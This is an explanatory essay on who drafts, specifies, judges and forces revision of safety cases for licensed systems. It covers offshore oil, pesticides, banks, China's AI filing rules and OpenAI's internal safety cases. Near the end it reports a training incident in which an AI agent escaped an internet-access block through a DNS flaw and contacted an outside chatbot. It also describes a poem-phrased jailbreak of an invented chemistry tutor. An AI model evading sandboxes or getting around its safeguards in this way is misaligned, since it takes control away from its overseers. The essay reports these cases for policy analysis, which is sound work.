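# Who writes and revises safety cases when AI is licensed

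## What a safety case is and what it means to control one

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough in a stated setting. The firm that builds or runs the system usually writes it, and someone else reads it before deciding whether the system may go ahead. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the practice first appeared formally in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and has since spread to railways, petrochemical plants, aircraft, military equipment and self-driving cars. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) have recently begun writing safety cases too.

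In some of these industries, a firm cannot get a license without a safety case. A license here means any permission a firm needs from a public authority to build, release or operate a system, including approvals and permits. When a license depends on a safety case, control of that document is worth having. Control includes several powers, and different parties often hold them.

### The four parts

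The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests and studies advanced models, takes its definition of a safety case from a Ministry of Defence standard. Under that standard, the case must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" for a given use in a given environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. It illustrates them with a sketch of a safety case for an AI model that anyone with a free online account can use.

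The scope describes the system and the conditions under which the argument holds: how the developer trained the model, who gets access, and what monitoring runs alongside it. In the sketch, the scope also covers a year of improvement from better prompting and from scaffolding (software around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in steps), plus a certain amount of further training. Beyond that, the developer has to write a new case.

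The objectives define "safe enough". The sketch sets the limit at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more, and the developer has to show that the risk is below it. Other industries often set two limits, and a firm whose risk falls between them must reduce it as far as is reasonable. An objective can also be a comparison, such as a self-driving car being at least as safe as a human driver.

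The argument in this example is that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried. The developer breaks this into a smaller claim for each dangerous capability, namely that the model falls short of it. The evidence for these claims includes test results, a report from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave, experts' reasons for drawing the capability lines where they did, and a forecast of how much the model might improve after release. Buhl and colleagues do not suggest that a case like this would be good enough for a real model. But the sketch does show that the burden of proof is on the developer, who has to persuade a reader who starts by assuming the system is unsafe.

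Scope is the easiest part of a safety case to skim, but it determines which uses and versions of a model the case covers. In an example from *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Google DeepMind could base a safety claim on its internal oversight, but a customer who buys the model can't reuse the claim because the oversight doesn't come with it. A safety case can also go out of date even if nobody edits it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that an AI system's risks shift when someone fine-tunes it, adds scaffolding or uses it in a new setting.

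The stated setting can also be a company's internal use of a model. AI companies use their strongest models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, so a safety case that covered only the public release would miss that period. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that whenever developers start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, they argue in writing that it is safe to deploy.

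Buhl and colleagues list four things a developer might argue in a safety case: that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, that it reliably behaves well, or that other AI systems have checked it. In 2024 only the argument from inability had reasonably established methods, and they expected it to stop working once models became capable enough. In its September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI still described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", though it also wanted structured safety documentation to be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Practitioners in older industries mostly think safety cases work, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that they do, and such evidence is hard to get.

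Feakins and colleagues complain instead that much of the AI work treats the safety case as something a developer writes at the point of deployment. In safety engineering it is a working document that starts with the design and lasts until the system is retired, and it is supposed to change the decisions engineers make. They warn of "paper safety", where the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the firm had already decided. If they are right, revision is part of what a safety case is, and the power to revise one matters as much as the power to write it.

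### Frameworks and checklists

AI companies have been publishing safety frameworks for longer than safety cases. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy for assessing and reducing risk across all its models, not an argument about any one of them. A recent example is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which describes how the company's safety and security practices line up with new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

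A framework might commit the company to extra safeguards for any model that scores above a set threshold on a hacking test. In a safety case, the company would argue that a particular model, released in a particular way, scores below that threshold, and would also have to defend the threshold itself. Buhl and colleagues insist that showing a developer followed its own framework isn't enough, because the framework may be wrong, and that the case must also explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable. A regulator who receives only a framework knows what the company has promised to do, but still has to work out whether the model is safe.

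A safety case also differs from a checklist of rules because the firm has to show that the risk is low enough, not just that it did the required things, such as using an approved design or running the latest tests. Running those tests is only evidence that the risk is low enough. A firm could meet every requirement on a poor checklist and still release something dangerous. It could also write a persuasive safety case for something dangerous, which is why the reader's skill matters so much. "Safety document" is a useful general term for all the texts a regulator may rely on, including safety cases, safety frameworks, drug labels and reports on particular models.

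### From draft to decision

Usually, the developer produces a safety case, a reviewer looks for flaws in it, and then someone with authority decides whether to go ahead. In practice, the case often returns to an earlier stage. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues draw the process as a loop in which both the red team, whose job is to attack the argument, and later the decision-maker can return the draft to its writer with comments.

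In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, as Buhl, Sett and colleagues describe, a regulator must approve the safety case before granting a license to build or operate. This formal approval is called acceptance. The firm then becomes the license holder and is responsible for the contents of the safety case, even if it paid consultants to write it.

A regulator with its own engineers can both review the argument in a safety case and rule on the license. Elsewhere, an outside reviewer reports to a regulator or a company's board, which makes the decision. When one body does both jobs, it can act on any flaw it finds, but nobody else checks its review.

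All of this can also happen without a license. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before it moves to outside users. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI's earlier guidelines called for several senior managers to review the safety case for a training run, each with the power to veto the run. These reviews could be demanding, but they are still the company's own, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board, and the company can change the procedure when it likes.

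Outside review is also possible without a license. OpenAI has proposed a federal law under which CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, would evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards but would not "approve or block deployments". The developer would still decide whether to deploy. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the proposal in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

### Five powers over one document

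"Who controls the safety case?" is therefore too blunt a question. At least five powers are involved.

Drafting is the most visible way to control a safety case. Whoever drafts the text chooses the argument, the wording, and what goes up front or in an appendix.

Someone also has to decide the required content, meaning the topics, tests, thresholds or exact wording that must appear no matter who writes the rest. According to Buhl, Sett and colleagues, a regulator usually sets the objectives and the developer chooses the arguments, sometimes with guidance on which arguments the regulator prefers. People have long disagreed about how far a regulator should go beyond that toward detailed rules.

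Judging is the power to decide whether the document, or a later revision of it, is good enough to take effect.

Before a license is issued, the power to judge whether a safety case is adequate is nearly the same as the power to force a change to it, because a firm that wants the license will rewrite whatever passage stands in the way. Once the license is issued and the system is running, the regulator has lost most of that leverage and may find the safety case inadequate without being able to do much about it. It then needs a direction to revise, which is a legally binding instruction to change the text. A request is much weaker because the firm may turn it down.

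The last power is to penalize a firm that refuses to revise its safety case, for example by fining it or suspending its license. Without this power, a direction to revise is unenforceable.

An invented example shows how these powers can be split between a firm and its regulator. Suppose a firm called Marlow wants to sell an AI chemistry tutor and needs a license from a regulator, the Agency. Marlow's staff write the safety case. The Agency's rules require them to include a test of whether the tutor will explain how to make a nerve agent, and the Agency sets the pass mark. The Agency rejects the draft because Marlow ran the test only in English. Marlow repeats the test in four more languages and gets its license. Six months later, students discover that the tutor gives dangerous answers if they phrase the question as a poem, and the Agency directs Marlow to redo the test and rewrite the chapter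 on safeguards within thirty days. Marlow thinks the chapter is fine and does nothing. On day thirty-one, the Agency suspends the license and the tutor goes offline.

Marlow wrote all of that safety case. The Agency decided what it had to contain, judged the result, forced the change and imposed the consequence, so it would be odd to call this self-regulation. Writing the case still gave Marlow some influence, because its staff decided how to argue that the tutor was safe, and that probably affected where the Agency looked for problems.

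If the Agency's officials wrote the safety case themselves, they would have to learn from Marlow which chemistry texts it used in training, how often the filters failed, and whether the tutor that students use in June is the one Marlow tested in March. If Marlow ran the nerve agent test nine times and gave them only the three best results, they would write a misleading safety case in good faith. Running their own tests would help a good deal, but Marlow would have to supply the model, and they couldn't demand records they didn't know existed.

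Outside assessors already work under such limits. In November 2026, OpenAI let four groups in to examine its models. One of them, Apollo Research, agreed not to publish what employees told it unless OpenAI formally attested to it or Apollo could establish it independently, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Any regulator of frontier AI would start out knowing less than the developers, who know what data they trained on, which safety problems came up and how their models did on internal tests. Developers keep much of this private, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The models also change within months. Less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI had a successor lined up, then cancelled its release because it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently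 Aligned*.

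## Who writes the first draft

In most licensing regimes, the firm applying for the license writes the first draft. Oil companies write the safety cases for their own platforms, nuclear operators write them for their own reactors, and drug companies draft the labels that regulators later approve. Britain chose this arrangement for offshore oil after a disaster, and advocates of safety cases for frontier AI now give some of the same reasons for it, though it can seem strange to let the applicant write the draft.

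### Piper Alpha

On July 6, 1988, leaking gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform that Occidental Petroleum operated in the British North Sea. The explosion and the fires that followed killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and published 106 recommendations in 1990. The first was that the law should require operators to submit a safety case to the regulator for each installation (quoted in Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*).

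The rules at the time were detailed, and approved bodies inspected each platform's design and construction against published guidance. The Department of Energy enforced safety and was also responsible for oil production. An operator could comply without ever having to assess the platform as a whole for hazards that might kill the people on it.

Piper Alpha's night crew started a pump without knowing that the day shift had taken off its safety valve for maintenance. The platform's procedure for handing over maintenance permits had broken down. A government inspector had toured the platform weeks earlier, and Cullen thought such inspections were too superficial to reveal much about how the company managed safety.

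Cullen wanted each operator to produce a safety case that identified the major hazards and showed that the operator had controls for them and managed safety adequately. He thought the main purpose was for the company to assure itself that its operations were safe, and that demonstrating this to a regulator came second. The government moved responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive in 1991 and made safety cases compulsory the following year. By the end of 1995, no installation could operate without a case that the regulator had accepted. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the European Union introduced the same requirement for offshore operators.

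### Why the operator holds the pen

The plainest reason for the operator to write the first draft is that it knows more about the system than the government does. Thompson and Taylor list twelve things a regulator's specialist might want to know about just one system on a platform, which protects equipment from too much pressure. They include the alarm settings, the size of the opening in each relief valve, and how far the temperature drops when a valve lifts. The operator has this information in its files or can work it out, but a government author would have to request it item by item.

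Writing a safety case is also supposed to benefit the writer. An engineer who has to explain why a relief valve is big enough must do the calculation or find whoever did it, and sometimes learns that nobody did. Thompson and Taylor describe it as widely accepted that writing a safety case during design makes major accidents less likely. Buhl and colleagues expect something similar for AI, where they think an explicit argument is a useful way to stress-test a developer's own risk assessment. That's plausible, but wide acceptance doesn't show that anyone has measured the effect.

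The benefit also depends on who does the writing. If an operator buys its safety case from a consultancy, the consultants are the ones who learn about the platform. Thompson and Taylor, who work for a consultancy themselves, ask whether safety cases of more than 800 pages do much beyond "keeping consultants and others busy in well-paid jobs". They think some cases satisfy the regulator but most of the crew never read them. They would still have the operator write the case, but for more readers. Their suggestions include a short version for the workforce and a slimmer case built around the equipment whose failure could cause a major accident. They don't want a standard template, because filling one in could easily become box-ticking.

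Having the operator write the first draft also makes it clear who is responsible. Since 1974, British safety law has rested on the principle that whoever creates a risk has to control it, and Cullen built his regime on that law. An operator that has written "this valve will hold" can't easily claim after an accident that it was relying on the government's judgment. If officials had written the sentence, they would share the blame, and they would have to judge their own work when the operator applied for its license.

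### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineering professor who studies accidents, objects to asking the author of a safety case to show that a system is safe. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people with this goal tend to look for evidence of safety, give it extra weight and explain away evidence against it. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, which affects honest people too.

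Leveson pointed out that engineers already try to design safe systems and to convince themselves that they have succeeded, so a document that collects their reasons may not add much. She preferred traditional hazard analysis, in which the analyst starts from an accident and works backward to find how the system could cause it. In her view, the author of a safety case should try to show that the system is unsafe.

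The task an engineer is given affects how they test a product. An engineer whose job is to show that Marlow's chemistry tutor, the invented product from the previous section, won't explain nerve agents asks it about nerve agents, sees it refuse and records the refusal. If the job is to get the recipe out of the tutor, the engineer will soon try asking in other languages and in poetry. The two engineers could be equally honest and skilled, or even be the same person in different weeks.

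The critics also have real examples, such as the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire and crashed in 2006. The engineers who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

Safety-case practitioners generally accept that the bias exists but reply that good practice already allows for it. The Ministry of Defence standard behind AISI's definition of a safety case tells contractors to search for counter-evidence and document the search. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two longtime researchers on safety arguments, ask for more in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want the safety case's author to write down "defeaters", specific reasons a claim might be false, and deal with each one in the case. For Marlow, one defeater would be "the filter may only recognize direct questions", and the safety case would need evidence against it.

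Practitioners can also fairly say that the problem isn't unique to safety cases. A firm that only has to send test results to an inspector still chooses which tests to run, and may choose easy ones. A safety case at least requires the firm to explain why its tests are enough, which gives a hostile reader an argument to attack.

That is a good answer to anyone who would go back to checklists, but it doesn't fully answer Leveson. A team that wants the license will tend to think of doubts it can resolve, and listing defeaters doesn't change that unless someone with a different incentive adds to the list. There is also little experimental evidence on how much these techniques reduce the bias. Both sides want somebody to try hard to prove the case wrong, but they disagree on whether to trust the author to do it.

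Having a public official write the first draft wouldn't automatically help. An official whose job was to argue that a system was safe could fall into the same habit, though without the firm's financial stake in the result. The better argument for a public author is that officials could form their own view of the evidence instead of arguing for safety. The EU has tried this in several fields.

### When a public authority writes

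For industrial chemicals, the main problem with having officials write the risk assessments was volume. Under a 1993 regulation, national authorities wrote them for chemicals already on the European market, which numbered about 100,000. They chose 141 as priorities and still hadn't finished those when the EU replaced the system in 2007. Under the new law, known as REACH, the companies that make or import a chemical in large enough quantities write its safety report. A regulator of frontier AI would have far fewer systems to assess, so volume alone doesn't rule out having officials write the safety cases. But an AI system, unlike a chemical, may change while they are writing.

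The EU's Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive of 2014 splits the writing between the bank and a public body called the resolution authority. The bank writes a recovery plan, which sets out how it would save itself if it got into serious trouble, for example by selling a subsidiary or raising new capital. The resolution authority writes a resolution plan, which sets out what the authority would do with the bank if the rescue failed, such as selling it, splitting it up, or forcing its creditors to take losses.

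The split makes sense because each author would have to carry out its own plan. A bank's managers know which subsidiary they could sell quickly, and they would sell it themselves. Those managers may have lost their jobs by the time the resolution plan comes into use, and they have a reason not to plan thoroughly for their own removal.

American practice follows a similar logic, although large US banks write plans that are also called resolution plans. These describe how the bank would go through ordinary bankruptcy, which the company itself would enter. In 2016, the two reviewing agencies jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest banks.

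In Europe, a bank writes its own recovery plan and a supervisor reviews it. If the supervisor finds serious deficiencies, the bank has two months to submit a better plan, with a possible extra month. If the new version is still inadequate, the supervisor can direct specific changes. The resolution authority writes the resolution plan, but it needs information from the bank about its contracts, debts and computer systems, and can require the bank to help draft the plan. The bank has a right to see a summary of the resolution plan, but not the whole plan.

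Public authorship therefore works best when the document is about what the authority itself will do. An AI regulator, for example, could reasonably write the plan for taking a dangerous model offline across many customers at once. It would be much worse placed to write the argument that the model is safe, because almost everything in that argument would come from the developer. Pesticide approval in the EU shows what can happen when officials have to write that kind of document anyway.

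### Glyphosate

A company seeking EU approval for a pesticide's active ingredient submits a dossier of studies and its own summaries of them. One member state's authorities then write an assessment, other countries and the European Food Safety Authority review it, and the European Commission and the member states decide. Formally, the applicant supplies evidence and a public authority writes the safety document.

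When the EU's approval of the weedkiller glyphosate came up for renewal, Germany handled the review, and its Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) assessed the health risks. The applicants were a group of companies called the Glyphosate Task Force, which included Monsanto. The EU renewed the approval for five years in late 2017.

Members of a European Parliament committee on pesticide approvals then commissioned a study of who had written the assessment. In *Detailed Expert Report on Plagiarism and superordinated Copy Paste*, Weber and Burtscher-Schaden (2019) measured how much of its text matched the applicants' submission. Stefan Weber is a plagiarism researcher, and Helmut Burtscher-Schaden is a biochemist at an Austrian environmental group that had campaigned against glyphosate. The group's campaign is a reason to read his conclusions with some care, though anyone with both documents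 can check for matching text. Two outside plagiarism specialists reviewed the work.

Weber and Burtscher-Schaden put the copying into two categories. The first, which they called "superordinated copy paste", was copying covered by a general notice. BfR had told readers that it was reproducing the applicants' descriptions of the industry's own toxicology studies because there were so many studies, and it had set its own comments in italics. The second category was plagiarism, which Weber and Burtscher-Schaden limited to cases where BfR presented the applicants' words as its own.

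They found plagiarism only in the chapters on published studies of glyphosate's health risks, where it made up 50.1% of the content, although headlines such as EcoWatch's *EU Approval of Glyphosate Based on Review That Plagiarized Monsanto Studies* could suggest that officials had copied the whole review. Scientists outside the companies conducted most of these studies, and some had reported harm. According to Quartz's *A plagiarism scandal rocking the EU*, the copied text described the studies' design and results and judged how relevant and reliable they were. So the applicants had supplied some of the reasons for discounting evidence against their own product, and BfR had presented those reasons as its own judgment.

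BfR rejected the accusation in *Independence and quality assurance of the European glyphosate assessment* (2019), a statement dated the day before the study was presented in Strasbourg. The institute wrote that its only criterion for considering a study's results was the quality of the science and the evidence. It also defended the copying as normal practice, in which an authority checks an applicant's text and keeps the passages it agrees with. Noichl objected to this response in *Open letter from Maria Noichl, Member of the European Parliament, to BfR*, writing on behalf of the members who had commissioned the study. BfR published its reply a week later.

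Some of BfR's defense is reasonable. An official could read a study closely, decide that the applicant had summarized it correctly and see no point in rewording the summary. Matching text can't show whether that happened. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden argued that the plagiarism affected the validity of BfR's conclusion on glyphosate, but their measurements can't establish this, because half of a chapter could be copied and still be correct.

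BfR's reply is less convincing on what readers needed to know. A public author is useful mainly because it gives a second opinion, but readers of those chapters could not tell where BfR's own assessment began. BfR had already avoided this problem in the chapters on industry studies by using a notice and italics. If the license had been based on a document openly written by the company, readers would at least have known whose argument it was.

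The EU still has public authorities write the assessments, but authorities from four countries shared the next one on glyphosate. Since 2021, the EU has published the studies behind such applications so that outsiders can check the evidence too.

### Frontier AI developers as authors

Frontier AI developers write their own safety documents, even though they don't need a license for their models. Anthropic publishes risk reports, some of which outsiders have reviewed, and OpenAI now prepares safety cases.

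In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage, because a model's surroundings change as it moves from research to outside customers. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the policy, a model in research works in an environment sealed off from the internet. Once employees start using it for their ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI can then no longer argue that the model is safe because it can't get out, so it has to rely more on the model's own good behavior and on monitoring, and it needs different evidence.

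OpenAI's employees write the safety cases, and the guidelines the company published in September describe how colleagues should challenge them. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026) that someone from a different team looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent. The team training the model then has to respond. This is close to what Leveson asked for, because at least one person has the job of showing that the case is wrong. However, that person still works for OpenAI and may soon have to work with the training team again.

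OpenAI employs the people who do this writing, so it can also lose or dismiss them. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and criticized the company's safety culture in an essay in October. According to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he thought AI firms weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

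The company also fired Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases program, along with two other safety researchers. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's oversight bodies, says the dismissals made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts. The letter acknowledges that different versions of events were circulating, and it gives only one side of the dispute. Even so, a dissent is only useful if the person writing it isn't worried about being fired.

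Approval also stays inside the company. Under the September guidelines, the managers who can veto a training run are the head of research or a research vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The senior leader in charge of the run is accountable for the case, and OpenAI intends to count safety in performance reviews. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the vetoes but wanted the board and ordinary technical staff to have them too, so that the vetoes weren't all held at one level of management.

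The November policy adds two bodies. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, may review the company's decisions about whether its protections are sufficient, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's safety framework from April 2025, the group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them, and the committee oversees the result. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

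A model needs a safety review each time it moves to the next stage, but OpenAI prepares an explicit safety case only before certain reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make the model significantly more capable. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described this rule in a post covered by Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*. The September guidelines also apply only to this kind of training, not to deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

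So the trigger depends on a forecast by the company that wants to start the run. If OpenAI expects only a modest improvement, this rule doesn't require it to write a case, and it may not learn that the forecast was wrong until the model is already more capable. Under a licensing law, a regulator could set the trigger, perhaps using something easier to check in advance, such as the computing power a run will use. That would require cases for some harmless runs and miss some dangerous ones, but the developer couldn't avoid it by predicting a modest improvement.

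A discovery during training can reopen a case as well. If someone finds a problem that might invalidate the argument, such as a new security hole, the guidelines call for a plan to pause every affected run. OpenAI had found such a hole eight days before it published the guidelines. On September 20, an AI agent working on a search task in training got around the block on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. It exploited a flaw in the setup of the DNS, which matches internet names to addresses. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software flagged the behavior within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the task kept running for about another two and a half hours.

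OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it investigated, and added two independent layers of blocking. It lifted the pause on October 1 without needing an outside body to accept a revised safety case.

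## Fixing what the document must contain

OpenAI decides what its safety cases contain. A regulator could take away much of that choice and still leave the writing to the firm. From least to most restrictive, it could list topics the firm must cover, require a particular test, set a threshold the results must meet, or dictate exact wording.

For Marlow's chemistry tutor, the Agency could ask for a chapter on dangerous chemistry and leave the rest to Marlow. It could tell Marlow to ask the tutor 500 questions in five languages, and refuse a license if more than two answers were dangerous. It could also give Marlow the exact wording of the warning that students must see when they log in.

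### From topics to exact words

Britain's offshore rules rely mostly on lists of topics. Schedule 6 of *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* has 24 paragraphs on what the safety case for a production platform must contain. The operator must state the largest number of people it expects on board and how many it can accommodate. It must also summarize how workers took part in preparing the safety case. For any pipeline that could cause a major accident, the operator must say what the pipeline carries and how much it holds at its maximum allowed pressure. Other paragraphs cover the seabed, the weather, well control and fire prevention.

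The operator must also describe a temporary refuge and the routes to it and from it to the evacuation points. Many of the men who died on Piper Alpha had gathered in the living quarters, which filled with smoke while they waited for rescue, and Cullen recommended a proper refuge. Schedule 6 does not specify how large the refuge must be or how many hours it must keep smoke out, so the operator proposes and defends those figures.

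A list like this ensures that a company addresses a subject, but not that it has anything useful to say. For example, Schedule 1, which covers a company's general policy on preventing major accidents, includes measures for "a strong safety culture", but a company without one could still write a paragraph that reads well.

Requiring a particular test makes it harder for a firm to rely on persuasive writing, and lets the regulator compare firms. A numerical threshold goes further, because the regulator decides how safe is safe enough. The number can be a direct limit on risk, like the one-in-ten-million chance in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, or a stand-in, such as a score on a test of dangerous capabilities. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases for frontier AI to use stand-ins or broad aims, and to move toward direct measures of risk as methods improved. But a threshold is weak without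 a required test, because the firm can pick whichever test gives it the best score.

The most familiar example of regulators setting exact wording is drug labels, for which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes proposes the text. China also dictates some wording for AI products. According to a law firm's overview by 解, 任 and 周 (2026), *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, services that swap faces or imitate voices must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. A draft rule from April 2026 would require a label with the words "digital human" to stay on screen for as long as a virtual presenter appears.

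These labels are public warnings, and dictated wording suits them because every reader should get the same warning. It works much less well for an argument that a system is safe, because the firm would be putting its name to someone else's reasons.

### China's registration of generative AI

China's registration scheme for public AI services sets required topics, test methods and pass marks. Since August 2023, the Interim Measures on generative AI have covered services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. This requirement covers the usual chatbots and image generators but not models that a company uses only internally, an exclusion that would be a large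 gap for frontier AI.

According to the Guangzhou municipal government's guide to the process, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the firm gets a form from the provincial internet regulator, assesses its own model and writes a report. It attaches its rules for labeling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also gives officials test accounts, some with its extra content filters on and some with them off, so they can see how the model behaves without those filters.

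The provincial office then reads the documents and tests the model. If the filing falls short, officials tell the firm what to fix, and the firm revises the documents or adjusts the model and resubmits. When the provincial office is satisfied, it sends the filing to the national office, which reviews the paperwork and the technology again. The firm gets a filing number if it passes this second review and has to file again if it fails.

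An older set of rules, from 2018, explicitly gives officials a similar power. The rules, translated by Creemers in *Translation* (2018), apply to internet services that can sway public opinion. A firm may assess itself or hire someone else to do it, but it is responsible for the result either way. If officials find the report deficient or the method "manifestly unsuitable", they must order the firm to repeat the assessment by a deadline. If the report is only unclear, they may ask for an explanation.

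It is unclear how far the 2018 rules still govern AI filings. A draft of the Interim Measures referred to them, but the final version mentions only "relevant state provisions". The pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, who interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024, found in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that the separate filing for generative AI developed in practice before anyone wrote a formal law for it.

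Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to a license. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many firms only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan thought officials ran the process more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan. Officials could test a model before launch and keep it offline, sometimes through several rounds of retraining. One lawyer said it wasn't really possible to fail, because a firm could always adjust the model and try again. But some firms might keep trying for a long time, and the CAC publishes only the filings that succeed.

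Zhang's description fits a lighter procedure better. If an app only calls a model that has already been filed, the local office registers the app, and under the Guangzhou guide the firm needn't submit a security assessment report. By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed the full filing and 955 apps or features had registered under the lighter procedure, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

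Large foreign companies also go through the process. *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026) reports that Apple got approval for its AI features on iPhones in July 2026, and that a registration covering tablets and laptops followed in November. The full filing is a license under the definition used so far.

China has since extended the assessment duty to AI companions, and it specifies some of the occasions for writing a report as well as the report's contents. Under rules in force since July 2026, a provider must send the provincial regulator a security assessment report when it launches such a service, when new technology substantially changes the service, and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

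### Questions and pass marks

For generative AI, the details are in a national standard that took effect on November 1, 2025. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, provides an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard is formally only a recommendation, but firms treat it as the benchmark for filing a large model, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026).

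The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern content the state regards as a threat to its political values or security, including incitement to subvert state power and the promotion of terrorism. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The remaining 14 cover commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

The firm then builds its own banks of questions and tests the model on random samples from them. An appendix gives these minimums:

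| What the firm tests | Size of question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers avoid all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% safe in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data, checked by hand | None | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
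| Training data, checked by software | None | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

The questions that a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and culture. This is a clever design, because without them a firm could pass both refusal tests by making the model refuse anything that sounded sensitive.

The 90% mark is less reassuring because it applies to all the risks together. The bank needs only 50 questions on promoting terrorism. If a firm wrote exactly 50 and the other 1,950 covered other risks, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 on terrorism. A model could get all 25 wrong and still score 97.5% by answering the rest correctly. It could also pass the refusal test, where only 20 of the 500 questions have to cover that risk. Officials might notice the problem when they tried the model themselves, but the pass marks wouldn't force them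 to reject it. A separate pass mark for each serious risk would fix this.

The appendix is also marked "for reference", but the main text requires the 90% rate, so a firm has more freedom over the method than over the result. CSET questions how far officials can enforce the standard's stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

### Detailed rules or a safety case

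A regulator could write detailed rules like these for frontier AI, or let each developer argue in its own way that its system is safe. Buhl and colleagues compare the two approaches and don't think either is better in the abstract.

Flexibility is the main attraction of safety cases. A developer can use whatever methods suit its system, and can try new ones without waiting for the regulator to change a rule. Rules are slow to write, can lock in methods that have stopped working, and give developers little reason to do more than comply. China's standard grew out of a technical document from February 2024 and took effect 21 months later, which is a long time in AI. Firms must update their questions at least monthly and their keywords at least weekly under the appendix, but the new questions still have to fit the existing 31 risks.

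Rules usually cost a firm less to follow than safety cases cost to produce, and the firm can be more confident that it complies. The exception is a badly written rule that makes every firm do pointless work. The regulator spends most of its money early, on writing the rules and keeping them up to date, and can then check compliance fairly cheaply. With safety cases, the regulator can start sooner but has to read each argument closely.

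The number of firms matters a great deal here. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was already struggling with the volume of filings, when fewer than 200 models had passed. It would be hard to find enough experts to review more than a thousand separate safety cases. Frontier AI, by contrast, has only a handful of developers, and they have the resources to write long documents.

Rules should also lead to more consistent decisions. Anyone can read them, and two inspectors who count the same unsafe answers should agree on whether a model passed. The verdict on a safety case depends more on who reads it, and outsiders may never see the full text. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could publish guidance on how they review safety cases, explain individual decisions or submit to audits. Detailed rules don't guarantee consistency, though. The lawyers whom Bit Wise interviewed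 said that the process varied between firms and from one month to the next, and officials hadn't published what they tested for. Those interviews predate the current standard, so practice may have become more consistent since.

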